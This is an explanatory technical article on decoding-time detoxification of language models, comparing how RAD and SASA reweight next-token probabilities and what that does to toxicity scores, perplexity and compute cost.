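# Toxicity reduction and perplexity in decoding-time detoxification: RAD and SASA

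## How is text generated, and how are its toxicity and perplexity measured?

Decoding-time detoxification makes a language model's output less toxic without retraining the model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a weighted list of options. Detoxification methods of this kind change the weights just before each draw. They are needed because large models learn from web text that contains many insults, threats and slurs. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five language models non-toxic sentence openings and collected 25 continuations of each. For roughly half of the openings, at least one continuation was toxic.

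*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) proposed RAD, in which a small separate model rates the possible next tokens for toxicity. *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), which rates them using the internal representations of the model that is writing. Both methods have a strength setting, β. Raising β makes the output less toxic and generally less predictable. Predictability is usually measured by perplexity.

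### Sampling the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by giving every possible next word a probability. The model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

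p(i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, normally 1. The program draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. It then repeats the calculation with the longer text as input, so an unusual early token affects everything after it.

Jurafsky and Martin use the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example, with a vocabulary of only four tokens. The table below gives each token's logit and its probability at three temperatures. The last two columns show the same example under the two common forms of truncation, which are explained later.

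| Token | Logit | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 10 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it out. Adding an amount b to one token's logit multiplies that token's weight by exp(b) before the probabilities are rescaled, because softmax exponentiates the logits. Adding 1 to the logit of "your" raises its probability from 0.15 to 0.32, while the probabilities of "all" and "the" shrink but keep the same ratio to each other. Adding 1 to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. RAD and SASA both steer generation by adding β times a score to the logits, so their effect depends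 on how much the competing tokens' scores differ.

Few systems sample from the full vocabulary. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) traced the incoherence of text sampled that way to an unreliable tail of tens of thousands of tokens. Each is very improbable, but together they have enough probability that the program draws one fairly often. Truncation removes the tail and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the four-token example, "all", "the" and "your" together reach 0.92, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps them and removes "that".

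The difference matters because the number of reasonable next tokens varies widely. A small k makes the text bland when hundreds of tokens are reasonable, and a large k lets in unsuitable tokens when only one or two are. The nucleus includes more tokens in the first case and fewer in the second. Deng and Raffel used top-k sampling for RAD, with k set to 20 or 50. Ko and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 for both RAD and SASA when they compared them on GPT-2 Large, a model with about 770 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. In either case, steering acts only on the tokens that remain after truncation.

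### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to some language model. For a continuation of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln q(xᵢ | prompt, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where q is the probability that the scoring model gives to each token, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The quantity −ln q is the token's surprise. It is zero for a token that was certain and grows as the token becomes less likely. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise, or equivalently the inverse of the text's probability, with the n-th root taken to allow for length.

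Suppose the scoring model gives the four tokens of a continuation the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0025, its inverse is 400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, about 4.47. The model's average uncertainty was therefore equivalent to a choice among four or five equally likely tokens at each step. If the third token were replaced with one a hundred times less likely, with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would more than triple to about 14.1. In a continuation of 20 tokens, the usual maximum in these experiments, the same replacement would raise perplexity by only about 26 per cent. A large rise over 20 tokens therefore means that the continuation contains either several unlikely tokens or a few extremely unlikely ones.

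In work on detoxification, perplexity is measured with a larger model from the same family as the one that generated the text. GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, scores the output of GPT-2 Large, and Llama-2-70B scores that of Llama-2-7B (Llama is Meta's family of models). A separate scorer is necessary because steering alters the generator's probabilities, and its own choices would look likely under them. The scorer's input also includes the prompt, so a fluent sentence unrelated to it still raises perplexity, at least in the sentence's first words.

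Lower perplexity is not always better, since very predictable text tends to be repetitive, as Holtzman and colleagues showed. Perplexities are also hard to compare between experiments. Jurafsky and Martin warn that this is a problem when two scoring models split text into tokens differently, so a GPT-2 figure can't be compared directly with a Llama figure. Even with the same model and scorer, perplexity depends on the experimental set-up. On non-toxic prompts, with GPT-2 XL as the scorer, unsteered GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 25.45 in *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), 11.31 in Deng and Raffel's paper, and 6.62 in Ko and colleagues' paper, probably because each team sampled and averaged differently. A perplexity is therefore informative mainly when compared with the unsteered model's perplexity in the same experiment.

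### Prompts and toxicity scores

The standard test uses RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues built. They took sentences from a corpus of web pages linked from Reddit and scored each for toxicity. They then sampled 25,000 sentences from each of four equal bands of the toxicity scale, because a plain random sample would contain few toxic ones. They split each of the 100,000 sentences in half to get a prompt, about 12 tokens long on average, and a natural continuation. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic.

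The toxicity scores come from the Perspective API, a classifier from Google and its unit Jigsaw. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are calibrated as probabilities, so a score of 0.7 should mean a 70 per cent chance that the text is toxic. Researchers conventionally count anything above 0.5 as toxic. Google sometimes updates the classifier, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable.

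Liu and colleagues drew a random sample of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the dataset, and later papers, including RAD and SASA, reused it. The model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, which makes 250,000 continuations for every setting of every method. These prompts represent cases in which a user receives abuse without inviting it.

A harder subset, called "challenging", contains the 1,225 prompts for which all five unmodified models tested by Gehman and colleagues produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts are themselves toxic. Others seem harmless but end with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". In tests by Ko and colleagues, unsteered Llama-2-7B produced at least one toxic continuation for 19 per cent of the non-toxic prompts and 97 per cent of the challenging ones.

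Ko and colleagues also took prompts from AttaQ and BOLD. AttaQ, published in 2023, is a set of adversarial questions meant to provoke harmful answers. BOLD, from 2021, is a set of text openings for measuring social bias in open-ended generation. One of its sections covers American actors and actresses.

Two metrics summarise a model's toxicity on such a set. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5.

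Average maximum toxicity and toxic rate are both much stricter than an average over all continuations. In a test with two prompts, suppose 24 continuations of the first score 0.05 and one scores 0.80, while all 25 continuations of the second score 0.10. The first prompt has a slightly lower mean score than the second (0.08 against 0.10) but a much higher maximum (0.80 against 0.10). The average maximum toxicity of the test is 0.45 and the toxic rate is 50 per cent, although only one continuation in 50 is toxic. If every continuation independently had a 2 per cent chance of being toxic, about 40 per cent of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. To bring the toxic rate down to 1 per cent, the chance per continuation would have to fall to about one in 2,500.

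Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of continuations sampled. Gehman and colleagues generated text from the small version of GPT-2 without a prompt, and its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. Scores from tests with different numbers of continuations are therefore not comparable.

A model can achieve low toxicity and low perplexity by repeating the same few safe phrases whatever the prompt. Diversity scores guard against this. Dist-n is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) divided by the length of the text, averaged over prompts. Dist-2 counts pairs and Dist-3 counts triples. Treating words as tokens, "the cat sat on the cat" has six tokens and four distinct pairs, so its Dist-2 is 4/6, or 0.67. Unsteered GPT-2 Large scores 0.85 on both Dist-2 and Dist-3. Deng and Raffel report these scores for RAD, whereas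 the main results of Ko and colleagues include only toxicity and perplexity.

### Earlier ways to detoxify

The earlier methods either train the model further or intervene during generation. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT, 2020) continues the model's training on documents chosen for their low toxicity. Quark (2022) and PPO, a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, also retrain the model, using Perspective scores as the training signal. Plug-and-play language models (PPLM, 2020) use gradients from a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's hidden states during generation, without changing its weights. GeDi (2020) uses a second language model, trained to generate either toxic or non-toxic text, and applies Bayes' rule to calculate how toxic each possible next token would be. DExperts (2021) uses two additional models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained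 on toxic ones, and adds a multiple of the difference between their logits to the base model's logits.

Liu and colleagues tested several of these on GPT-2 Large with the 10,000 non-toxic prompts (1,000 for PPLM, because of its cost):

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.094 |
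| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 25.39 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.276 |
| DExperts (large) | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.334 |

Every method that lowered toxicity also raised perplexity, though at very different rates. GeDi more than doubled perplexity and still left the text more toxic than DExperts did. PPLM barely reduced toxicity here. Gehman and colleagues had earlier found PPLM the best of the methods they tried, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.32 on non-toxic prompts. However, they drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM and 25 for the others, which favours PPLM.

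Like GeDi and DExperts, RAD and SASA change the next-token probabilities and leave the model's weights alone. RAD replaces the pair of auxiliary language models with a single scoring model, and SASA needs no auxiliary model. Perplexity comparisons between the older methods and RAD or SASA need care. Deng and Raffel recomputed most of the older methods' toxicity scores, but for PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and DAPT they list the same perplexities as the table above, as do Ko and colleagues. DExperts' perplexity of 32.41 was 27 per cent higher than the unsteered model's in its own experiment, but it is nearly three times the 11.31 that Deng and Raffel report for unsteered GPT-2 Large.

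## How does RAD steer a model with a separate reward model?

RAD rates candidate tokens with a separate reward model, a small language model that Deng and Raffel retrained to rate text rather than write it. RAD needs only the base model's highest logits, so the same reward model can steer many base models.

### One step of the algorithm

RAD chooses each token in five steps:

1. The base model computes its logits, and the program keeps the k largest. These k tokens are the candidate set.
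2. The program appends each candidate to the text so far, which gives k texts that differ only in their last token.
3. The reward model gives each text a score ρ between 0 and 1. In detoxification, a high score means low toxicity.
4. The program adds β times the score to the candidate's logit.
5. Softmax turns the k adjusted logits into probabilities, and the program draws one token.

The drawn token joins the text, and the procedure starts again. In symbols, the probability of candidate i is

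p(i) = exp(zᵢ + βρᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + βρⱼ)

where the sum runs over the k candidates. Compared with the base model, the ratio between the probabilities of candidates i and j changes by a factor of exp(β(ρᵢ − ρⱼ)). The factor is 1 when the two rewards are equal, so RAD can't help at a step where every candidate is equally toxic, and has to steer the text away from such points earlier. Deng and Raffel gave no theoretical reason for adding the reward to the logits, but Ko and colleagues later proved that this form of reweighting is the best compromise between a high score and a small KL divergence from the base model.

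### An example with three candidates

Suppose the base model offers three candidate tokens. Token A is harmful and the most likely. Tokens B and C are harmless, and C is the least likely. The table shows how their probabilities change as β rises.

| | Reward | β = 0 | β = 5 | β = 22 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A (harmful) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Token B (harmless) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
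| Token C (harmless) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.485 | 0.886 | 0.925 | 0.940 |

At β = 5, the gap of 0.7 between A and B multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(3.5), or about 33, which nearly eliminates A. The gap of 0.05 between B and C multiplies the odds of C over B by only 1.28, so B stays well ahead of C, as in the base model.

Raising β from 5 to 50 adds just 0.054 to the average reward, because A has almost no probability left to lose. The extra strength instead moves probability from B to C, both harmless tokens, which makes the text less predictable but hardly any less toxic. The odds factor between C and B grows to about 12, and the program now draws C 80% of the time, although the base model gave it a 10% chance.

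### The reward model

Deng and Raffel built the reward model from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, about a sixth as many as GPT-2 Large. They replaced its output layer, which produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, with one that produces a rating. They trained the model for five passes over about 2 million online comments from the Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification dataset. Each comment has a toxicity label between 0 and 1, based on ratings by human annotators. Ko and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the labels are exactly 0. The model predicts toxicity, so RAD uses one minus the prediction as the reward.

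The labels describe whole comments, but during generation the reward model sees only unfinished text. Deng and Raffel therefore trained it on every prefix of every comment (the first token, the first two tokens and so on), with the label of the whole comment as the correct answer each time. For a comment of l tokens the loss, which training tries to minimise, is

L = Σₜ t (rₜ − r̂)² / S, with S = l(l + 1)/2

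where rₜ is the prediction after t tokens and r̂ is the label. Dividing by S makes the weights sum to 1. In a four-token comment the successive predictions have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and in a 20-token comment the last prediction counts 20 times as much as the first. Later prefixes deserve more weight because the first word or two seldom reveal how a comment will end.

Training RAD's reward model only on complete comments would not have been enough. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained this way can give arbitrary scores to partial texts, which are what RAD scores at nearly every step.

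Training on prefixes also makes the score an estimate of how toxic the finished text will be, based on how Jigsaw commenters continued from similar points. Many comments share an opening, and the squared error is smallest when the prediction for that opening equals the average of their labels. If ten equally long comments begin the same way, nine labeled 0 and one labeled 0.8, the best prediction for the shared opening is 0.08. RAD can use this estimate to avoid a phrase that tends to lead to abuse before any offensive word appears.

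On test comments, the reward model had a mean squared error of 0.0147, or a typical error of about 0.12. Two candidates at the same step share all their text except the last token, so the errors in their scores probably partly cancel. Even so, a gap of 0.05, like the one between B and C, is weak evidence that one continuation is less toxic than the other, yet at β = 50 RAD strongly favors the one scored as less toxic.

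### Caching and computing cost

Scoring k candidates at every step could be very slow. If the reward model reprocessed the whole text for each candidate, it would handle k tokens at the first step, 2k at the second and mk at the m-th, for a total of O(km²) over m steps.

RAD avoids the rereading because GPT-2 is a unidirectional model. Causal masking makes each token's internal representation depend only on that token and the ones before it. Appending a token leaves the earlier representations unchanged, so the program can cache them and compute only the new one. This reduces the total to O(km). With a 12-token prompt, a 20-token continuation and k = 20, the reward model would process 9,000 tokens without caching and about 412 with it. A bidirectional classifier would have to recompute all the representations each time, because each one also depends on later tokens.

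The memory needed for the stored representations grows with k. Deng and Raffel list this as a limitation because it reduces how much text a graphics processor can generate at once.

The RAD paper estimates the remaining computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, excluding embedding parameters. The reward model, GPT-2 Small, therefore uses 0.17 billion operations per token, or 3.4 billion for 20 candidates. GPT-2 Large uses 1.42 billion to produce a token, so adding RAD raises the total to 3.4 times the original. LLaMA 65B, a much larger model that Meta released in 2023, uses about 129 billion, so the same reward model adds 3 per cent.

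| Method | Cost with GPT-2 Large | Cost with LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, or retraining only | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| GeDi | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| RAD, k = 20 | 3.4 | 1.03 |
| PPLM | 4.0 | 4.00 |

By the same calculation, RAD with k = 50 takes about seven times as much compute as unsteered GPT-2 Large. With LLaMA 7B and k = 20, RAD adds about 26 per cent to the compute of the unsteered model.

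These figures count operations, so actual running times can differ. In the 2024 preprint of the SASA paper, Ko and colleagues timed RAD without caching. It took 5.5 hours instead of 2.1 with GPT-2 Large and 5.6 hours instead of 2.9 with Llama-2-7B, and it used 1.2 gigabytes of extra memory in both cases. A version with caching should be faster, but they did not measure one.

### Base models with a different tokenizer

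GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large use the same tokenizer, so each candidate token from the base model is also a single token for the reward model. LLaMA uses a different tokenizer. When it generates a word as two tokens, the reward model may have to rate the text after only the first, and GPT-2's tokenizer may split that fragment in a way that rarely occurs in ordinary comments.

Deng and Raffel suspected that this mismatch distorts the rewards. At β = 100 and k = 20, average maximum toxicity was 0.148 with GPT-2 Large but between 0.221 and 0.232 with the four LLaMA models, even though the LLaMA models were less toxic than GPT-2 Large before steering. They did not test this explanation. They recommended building the reward model from a small model in the base model's family.

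Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, did so for Llama 2 with a reward model built from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and the same tokenizer as Llama 2. At β = 100, RAD brought the average maximum toxicity of Llama-2-7B down to 0.123, well below the figures for the original LLaMA models. This fits the suspicion but doesn't establish it, because other differences could account for part of the improvement. The base model was newer, the reward model was about nine times larger than GPT-2 Small, and the Perspective API may have changed in the intervening year.

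The RAD implementation in IBM's AISteer360 toolkit handles the mismatch by converting every candidate back into plain text and encoding it again with the reward model's tokenizer. This works with any base model, but the code doesn't cache representations, so computation again grows as O(km²).

β also has a different effect in IBM's code, which rescales the rewards at each step so that the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose all the candidates are harmless, with rewards from 0.97 to 0.99. In Deng and Raffel's formula, β = 50 multiplies the odds of the best candidate against the worst by exp(1), or about 2.7. After rescaling, the factor is exp(50), so the worst candidate has almost no chance of being chosen even though it is harmless. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses this toolkit's version of RAD in its experiments,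 so its results may not be comparable with Deng and Raffel's at the same β.

### Cheaper reward models

A reward model from the base model's family can require a lot of computation. Deng and Raffel calculate that steering Llama-2-7B with TinyLlama, which rates 20 candidates, takes roughly four times as much computation as running Llama-2-7B unsteered. Troshin and colleagues therefore designed RAD-Q, a variant that needs only one pass of the reward model per generated token, regardless of the number of candidates, k.

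The original reward model takes each candidate as input. RAD-Q reads only the text so far and summarises it in a list of numbers, h. Every token v in the vocabulary already has a list of numbers of its own, its embedding e(v). RAD-Q computes the reward for adding v as

r(v) = ⟨h, w⟩ + ⟨h, W e(v)⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The list w and the matrix W hold values that the model learns in training. The first term rates the text so far and is the same for every candidate. The second estimates how much the token v would change that rating. Both require very little computation once the model has produced h.

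In exchange, RAD-Q is less flexible than the original reward model. The rewards can be arranged in a table with one row for every possible text and one column for every token. RAD-Q can produce only tables of low rank, in which every row is a combination of a limited number of basic patterns, at most 768 with GPT-2 Small. Troshin and colleagues describe a task that would need a higher rank, in which the model must block a surname after some first names but allow it after others. The original reward model can learn such a table. However, they found that the rewards it learned from the Jigsaw comments had a rank below the limit, so RAD-Q should be able to reproduce them.

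RAD-Q was trained in two versions, one directly on the Jigsaw labels and the other to imitate the scores of Deng and Raffel's reward model, a technique called distillation. Training both versions also pushed the second term towards zero for randomly chosen tokens, so that RAD-Q would leave the odds between unfamiliar tokens mostly unchanged. Without this step, perplexity was slightly worse.

The next table compares both versions with the original RAD on GPT-2 Large, using the 10,000 non-toxic prompts and k = 20. Each cell gives average maximum toxicity, then perplexity.

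| β | RAD | RAD-Q, distilled | RAD-Q, trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 / 11.73 | 0.301 / 11.70 | 0.278 / 11.71 |
| 50 | 0.184 / 12.09 | 0.212 / 11.98 | 0.185 / 12.26 |
| 100 | 0.149 / 12.64 | 0.160 / 12.67 | 0.143 / 14.79 |
| 200 | 0.115 / 14.98 | 0.117 / 15.78 | 0.113 / 25.31 |
| 300 | 0.099 / 19.08 | 0.097 / 24.53 | 0.102 / 45.82 |

Troshin and colleagues conclude that distilled RAD-Q performs on a par with RAD. Their averages mostly support this up to β = 200, but at β = 300 distilled RAD-Q has 29 per cent higher perplexity than RAD at nearly the same toxicity. The two differ more in toxic rate, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, which at β = 100 was 1.9 per cent for distilled RAD-Q and 0.5 per cent for RAD. The version trained on labels matches RAD's toxic rate at β = 100 but becomes much less fluent as β rises.

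On Llama-2-7B, distilled RAD-Q reached a toxicity of 0.142 at a perplexity of 25.28 with β = 100, while RAD reached 0.123 at 27.69. Interpolating between RAD-Q's results at β = 100 and β = 200 gives a toxicity of about 0.135 at RAD's perplexity, so the original keeps a small lead. (A different model, OLMo-1B, scored these texts, so the perplexities are not comparable with those for GPT-2.)

Rashid and colleagues built another single-pass reward model, FaRMA, to steer text towards human preferences. They did not design it specifically for detoxification. On a summarisation dataset, generation took 2.99 seconds on average, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier reward-guided methods. FaRMA's score for an unfinished text aims to match the reward of the best possible ending, whereas RAD's score is an average over endings.

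In their example against averaging, one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so a method that averages picks the second opening and misses the best text. For detoxification, though, averaging seems safer, because the program draws tokens at random and an opening that turns abusive half the time is worth avoiding even if its best ending is excellent.

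## How does SASA steer a model with its own representations?

SASA rates candidates with a linear classifier on the base model's own embeddings, so it needs no reward model. An embedding here is the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the text it has read so far. The model already computes this list, which it multiplies by a fixed matrix to get the logits for the next token. Ko and colleagues hypothesised that the list also contains enough information to tell toxic text from non-toxic text.

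### Finding the boundary

Before steering, SASA runs a labelled dataset through the base model once. Ko and colleagues used the Jigsaw comments, as Deng and Raffel had for RAD, and treated the 1,401,758 comments labelled exactly 0 as non-toxic and the other 597,754 as toxic. SASA therefore treats a comment labelled 0.1 the same as one labelled 1.0, whereas RAD's reward model learns to score them differently.

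For each comment, SASA stores the last token's embedding, the only one computed from the whole comment. In GPT-2 Large an embedding has 1,280 numbers, so each comment becomes a point in 1,280-dimensional space. The toxic and non-toxic comments form two overlapping clouds. SASA models each cloud as a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. The Gaussians have different centres, μ₁ for non-toxic comments and μ₂ for toxic ones, but share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction.

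For a text with embedding g, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

ln [N(g; μ₁, Σ) / N(g; μ₂, Σ)] = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2)

Each density contains a quadratic term in g, but the two terms are identical when Σ is the same, so they cancel. The remaining expression is linear. The points at which the two densities are equal therefore form a flat surface, the many-dimensional equivalent of a straight line. The classifier is

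f(g) = sign(wᵀ(g − b)), with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

where +1 means non-toxic and −1 means toxic. The vector b is the midpoint between the centres. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the non-toxic side.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which comments vary little. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the centres were (2, 1) for non-toxic comments and (0, 0) for toxic ones. The centres are twice as far apart in the first number, but w is (0.25, 2), so the second number gets eight times the weight. A text at (3, 0.2) falls just on the toxic side, even though its first number looks clearly non-toxic and its second only slightly toxic.

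These formulas give w and b without step-by-step training. They require labels, which determine the direction in the embedding space that corresponds to toxicity. For GPT-2 Large, w and b together have 2,560 numbers, compared with the 124 million parameters of RAD's reward model. In IBM's *SASA*, a tutorial for the AISteer360 toolkit, the program saves w and b to a file, so the user can change β without recomputing them.

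The boundary works for only one base model. Another model has a different embedding space, so the user has to run the comments through it and recompute w and b, which RAD doesn't require. SASA also needs access to both the embeddings and the logits. But it avoids RAD's problem with mismatched tokenizers, since the same model generates the text and supplies the embeddings.

SASA also differs from RAD in that it learns its boundary only from complete comments. During generation it has to rate unfinished text, and Deng and Raffel trained RAD's reward model on every prefix to prepare it for this. SASA may need such training less, because a language model's embedding has to support predictions about the next words and so may already contain information about how an unfinished sentence will continue.

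### One step of the algorithm

SASA chooses each token in five steps:

1. The base model computes its logits, and the program truncates the list to a candidate set.
2. The program appends each candidate to the text so far and runs the base model on the result, which gives one embedding gᵢ per candidate.
3. It computes each candidate's margin, mᵢ = wᵀ(gᵢ − b) / ‖w‖. This is the distance from the boundary, positive on the non-toxic side and negative on the toxic side.
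4. Softmax turns the margins into shares that sum to 1.
5. The program adds β times each share to the candidate's logit, applies softmax again and draws one token.

In symbols,

p(i) = exp(zᵢ + βsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + βsⱼ), with sᵢ = exp(mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ)

The second formula is the main difference from RAD, which adds β times the reward itself.

Ko and colleagues define the shares over the whole vocabulary but, to save time, score only the tokens left after truncation. The source code in IBM's *API reference* also truncates first, using the user's choice of top-k or nucleus sampling, and then computes the shares among the remaining candidates. If the settings remove no tokens, the code scores the entire vocabulary, which for GPT-2 means running the model on 50,257 candidates at every step. *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language* (2025), an MIT news article about the method, gives about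 10 as a typical number of candidates.

SASA computes the margin from the whole text, including the prompt, so the same word can have a high margin in one sentence and a low one in another. Ko and colleagues give the example of an angry message that ends with "I wish you". The base model gave "die" a probability of 0.03, among about 20 other candidates. "Die" had the most negative margin, and SASA reduced its probability to 0.003.

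SASA never subtracts from a logit, so "Die" became less likely only because other candidates received larger bonuses. MIT's description of SASA as encouraging tokens that put the sentence on the non-toxic side and penalising those that put it on the toxic side is only roughly right. Subtracting b changes all the margins at a step by the same amount, and softmax ignores a constant added to all its inputs, so the direction w affects which token SASA chooses but the position of the boundary does not. After a very toxic prompt, every candidate may have a negative margin, and the least negative one still gets the largest bonus.

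### An example with five candidates

Ko and colleagues illustrate one step with a toxic prompt. Nucleus sampling leaves five candidates for the next token. The last column of the table gives each candidate's surprise under the base model, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Candidate | Base probability | Probability with SASA | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
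| which | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1.17 |
| even | 0.04 | 0.99 | 3.22 |
| as | 0.04 | 0.00 | 3.22 |
| so | 0.03 | 0.00 | 3.51 |

None of these words is offensive in itself, so the margins must reflect where each word takes the sentence. SASA almost always picks "even", which the base model would pick once in 25 draws.

The expected surprise at this step is the average of the last column, weighted by how often the program draws each candidate. It is about 1.0 nats with the base probabilities and 3.2 nats with SASA's. Taking exponentials, the perplexity of the step rises from about 2.8 to 24. If the other 19 tokens of a 20-token continuation kept the same average surprise, this step alone would raise the perplexity of the whole continuation by about 11 per cent. (The calculation uses the base model's own probabilities, so a larger scoring model would give somewhat different numbers.)

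The odds of "even" against "which" rise from about 0.13 to 99, a factor of roughly 770. This requires the bonus for "even" to exceed the bonus for "which" by about 6.6. Two shares can't differ by more than 1, so β must have been at least about 6.6.

### How softmax divides the bonus

The shares always sum to 1, so the candidates' bonuses at each step add up to β. Suppose the three candidates from the RAD example, with the same base probabilities, have margins of −4, 1 and 3.

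| | Margin | Share | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A (harmful) | −4 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Token B (harmless) | 1 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Token C (harmless) | 3 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 5, SASA draws C 88 per cent of the time. At the same β, RAD draws B 67 per cent of the time and C 29 per cent, because the rewards for B and C, 0.90 and 0.95, are almost equal. Both methods nearly eliminate A, but SASA also nearly eliminates B, although B is harmless and the base model preferred it to C.

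How B and C share the bonus depends on the gap between their margins. With equal margins, they would split it evenly and keep their original ratio. With a gap of 2, C's share is about seven times B's, because softmax exponentiates the difference. Margins are distances in the embedding space and, unlike RAD's rewards, have no fixed range. If one base model's embeddings spread twice as widely as another's, its margins differ by twice as much, and one candidate gets a larger share of the bonus. The same β can therefore steer two base models by very different amounts.

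SASA divides its bonus among the candidates, so its steering is weaker when many of them are equally harmless. Suppose ten harmless candidates have equal margins and an eleventh, toxic candidate gets almost none of the bonus. At β = 10, each harmless candidate gets a bonus of 1, which multiplies its odds against the toxic one by about 2.7. At the same β, RAD would multiply those odds by exp(7), or about 1,100, if it gave the harmless candidates rewards of 0.9 and the toxic one 0.2.

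### Why the results level off

In the three-candidate example, C's probability is already above 99 per cent at β = 10, so increasing β further changes almost nothing. More generally, when β is large, SASA almost always selects the candidate with the largest margin.

This would explain why SASA's results level off. When Ko and colleagues raised β from 300 to 500 with Llama-2-7B and the challenging prompts, SASA's average maximum toxicity fell only from 0.442 to 0.426, and its perplexity rose only from 7.17 to 7.20. The same change in β lowered RAD's toxicity from 0.550 to 0.481 and raised its perplexity from 6.86 to 7.33. The explanation is an inference from the formula, and Ko and colleagues do not propose it.

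The levelling-off is gradual, probably because some steps need a much larger β than others before one candidate dominates. For example, if nine of ten candidates have the same margin and the tenth has a margin 0.1 higher, the tenth's share is 0.109 and each of the others has 0.099. Steering then multiplies the tenth candidate's odds against any one of the others by 1.1 at β = 10, 2.8 at β = 100 and about 180 at β = 500.

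RAD has the same limit in principle, since a large enough β would always select the candidate with the highest reward. The β needed depends on the gaps between rewards, which softmax doesn't widen. If the rewards of two harmless candidates differ by 0.005, β = 500 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward candidate by about 12. The other still has a real chance of being selected if the base model gave it a much higher probability.

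A method that nearly always makes the same choice produces similar continuations each time it runs on a prompt. Average maximum toxicity falls when a prompt's toxicity scores vary less, even if their mean stays the same. Part of SASA's improvement at high β could come from this loss of variety, but that is hard to check without diversity scores.

### Running time and memory

Ko and colleagues also timed SASA in the test in which they ran RAD without caching.

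| | GPT-2 Large, hours | GPT-2 Large, memory | Llama-2-7B, hours | Llama-2-7B, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.1 | 3.1 GB | 2.9 | 15.5 GB |
| SASA | 2.9 | 3.8 GB | 3.1 | 17.3 GB |
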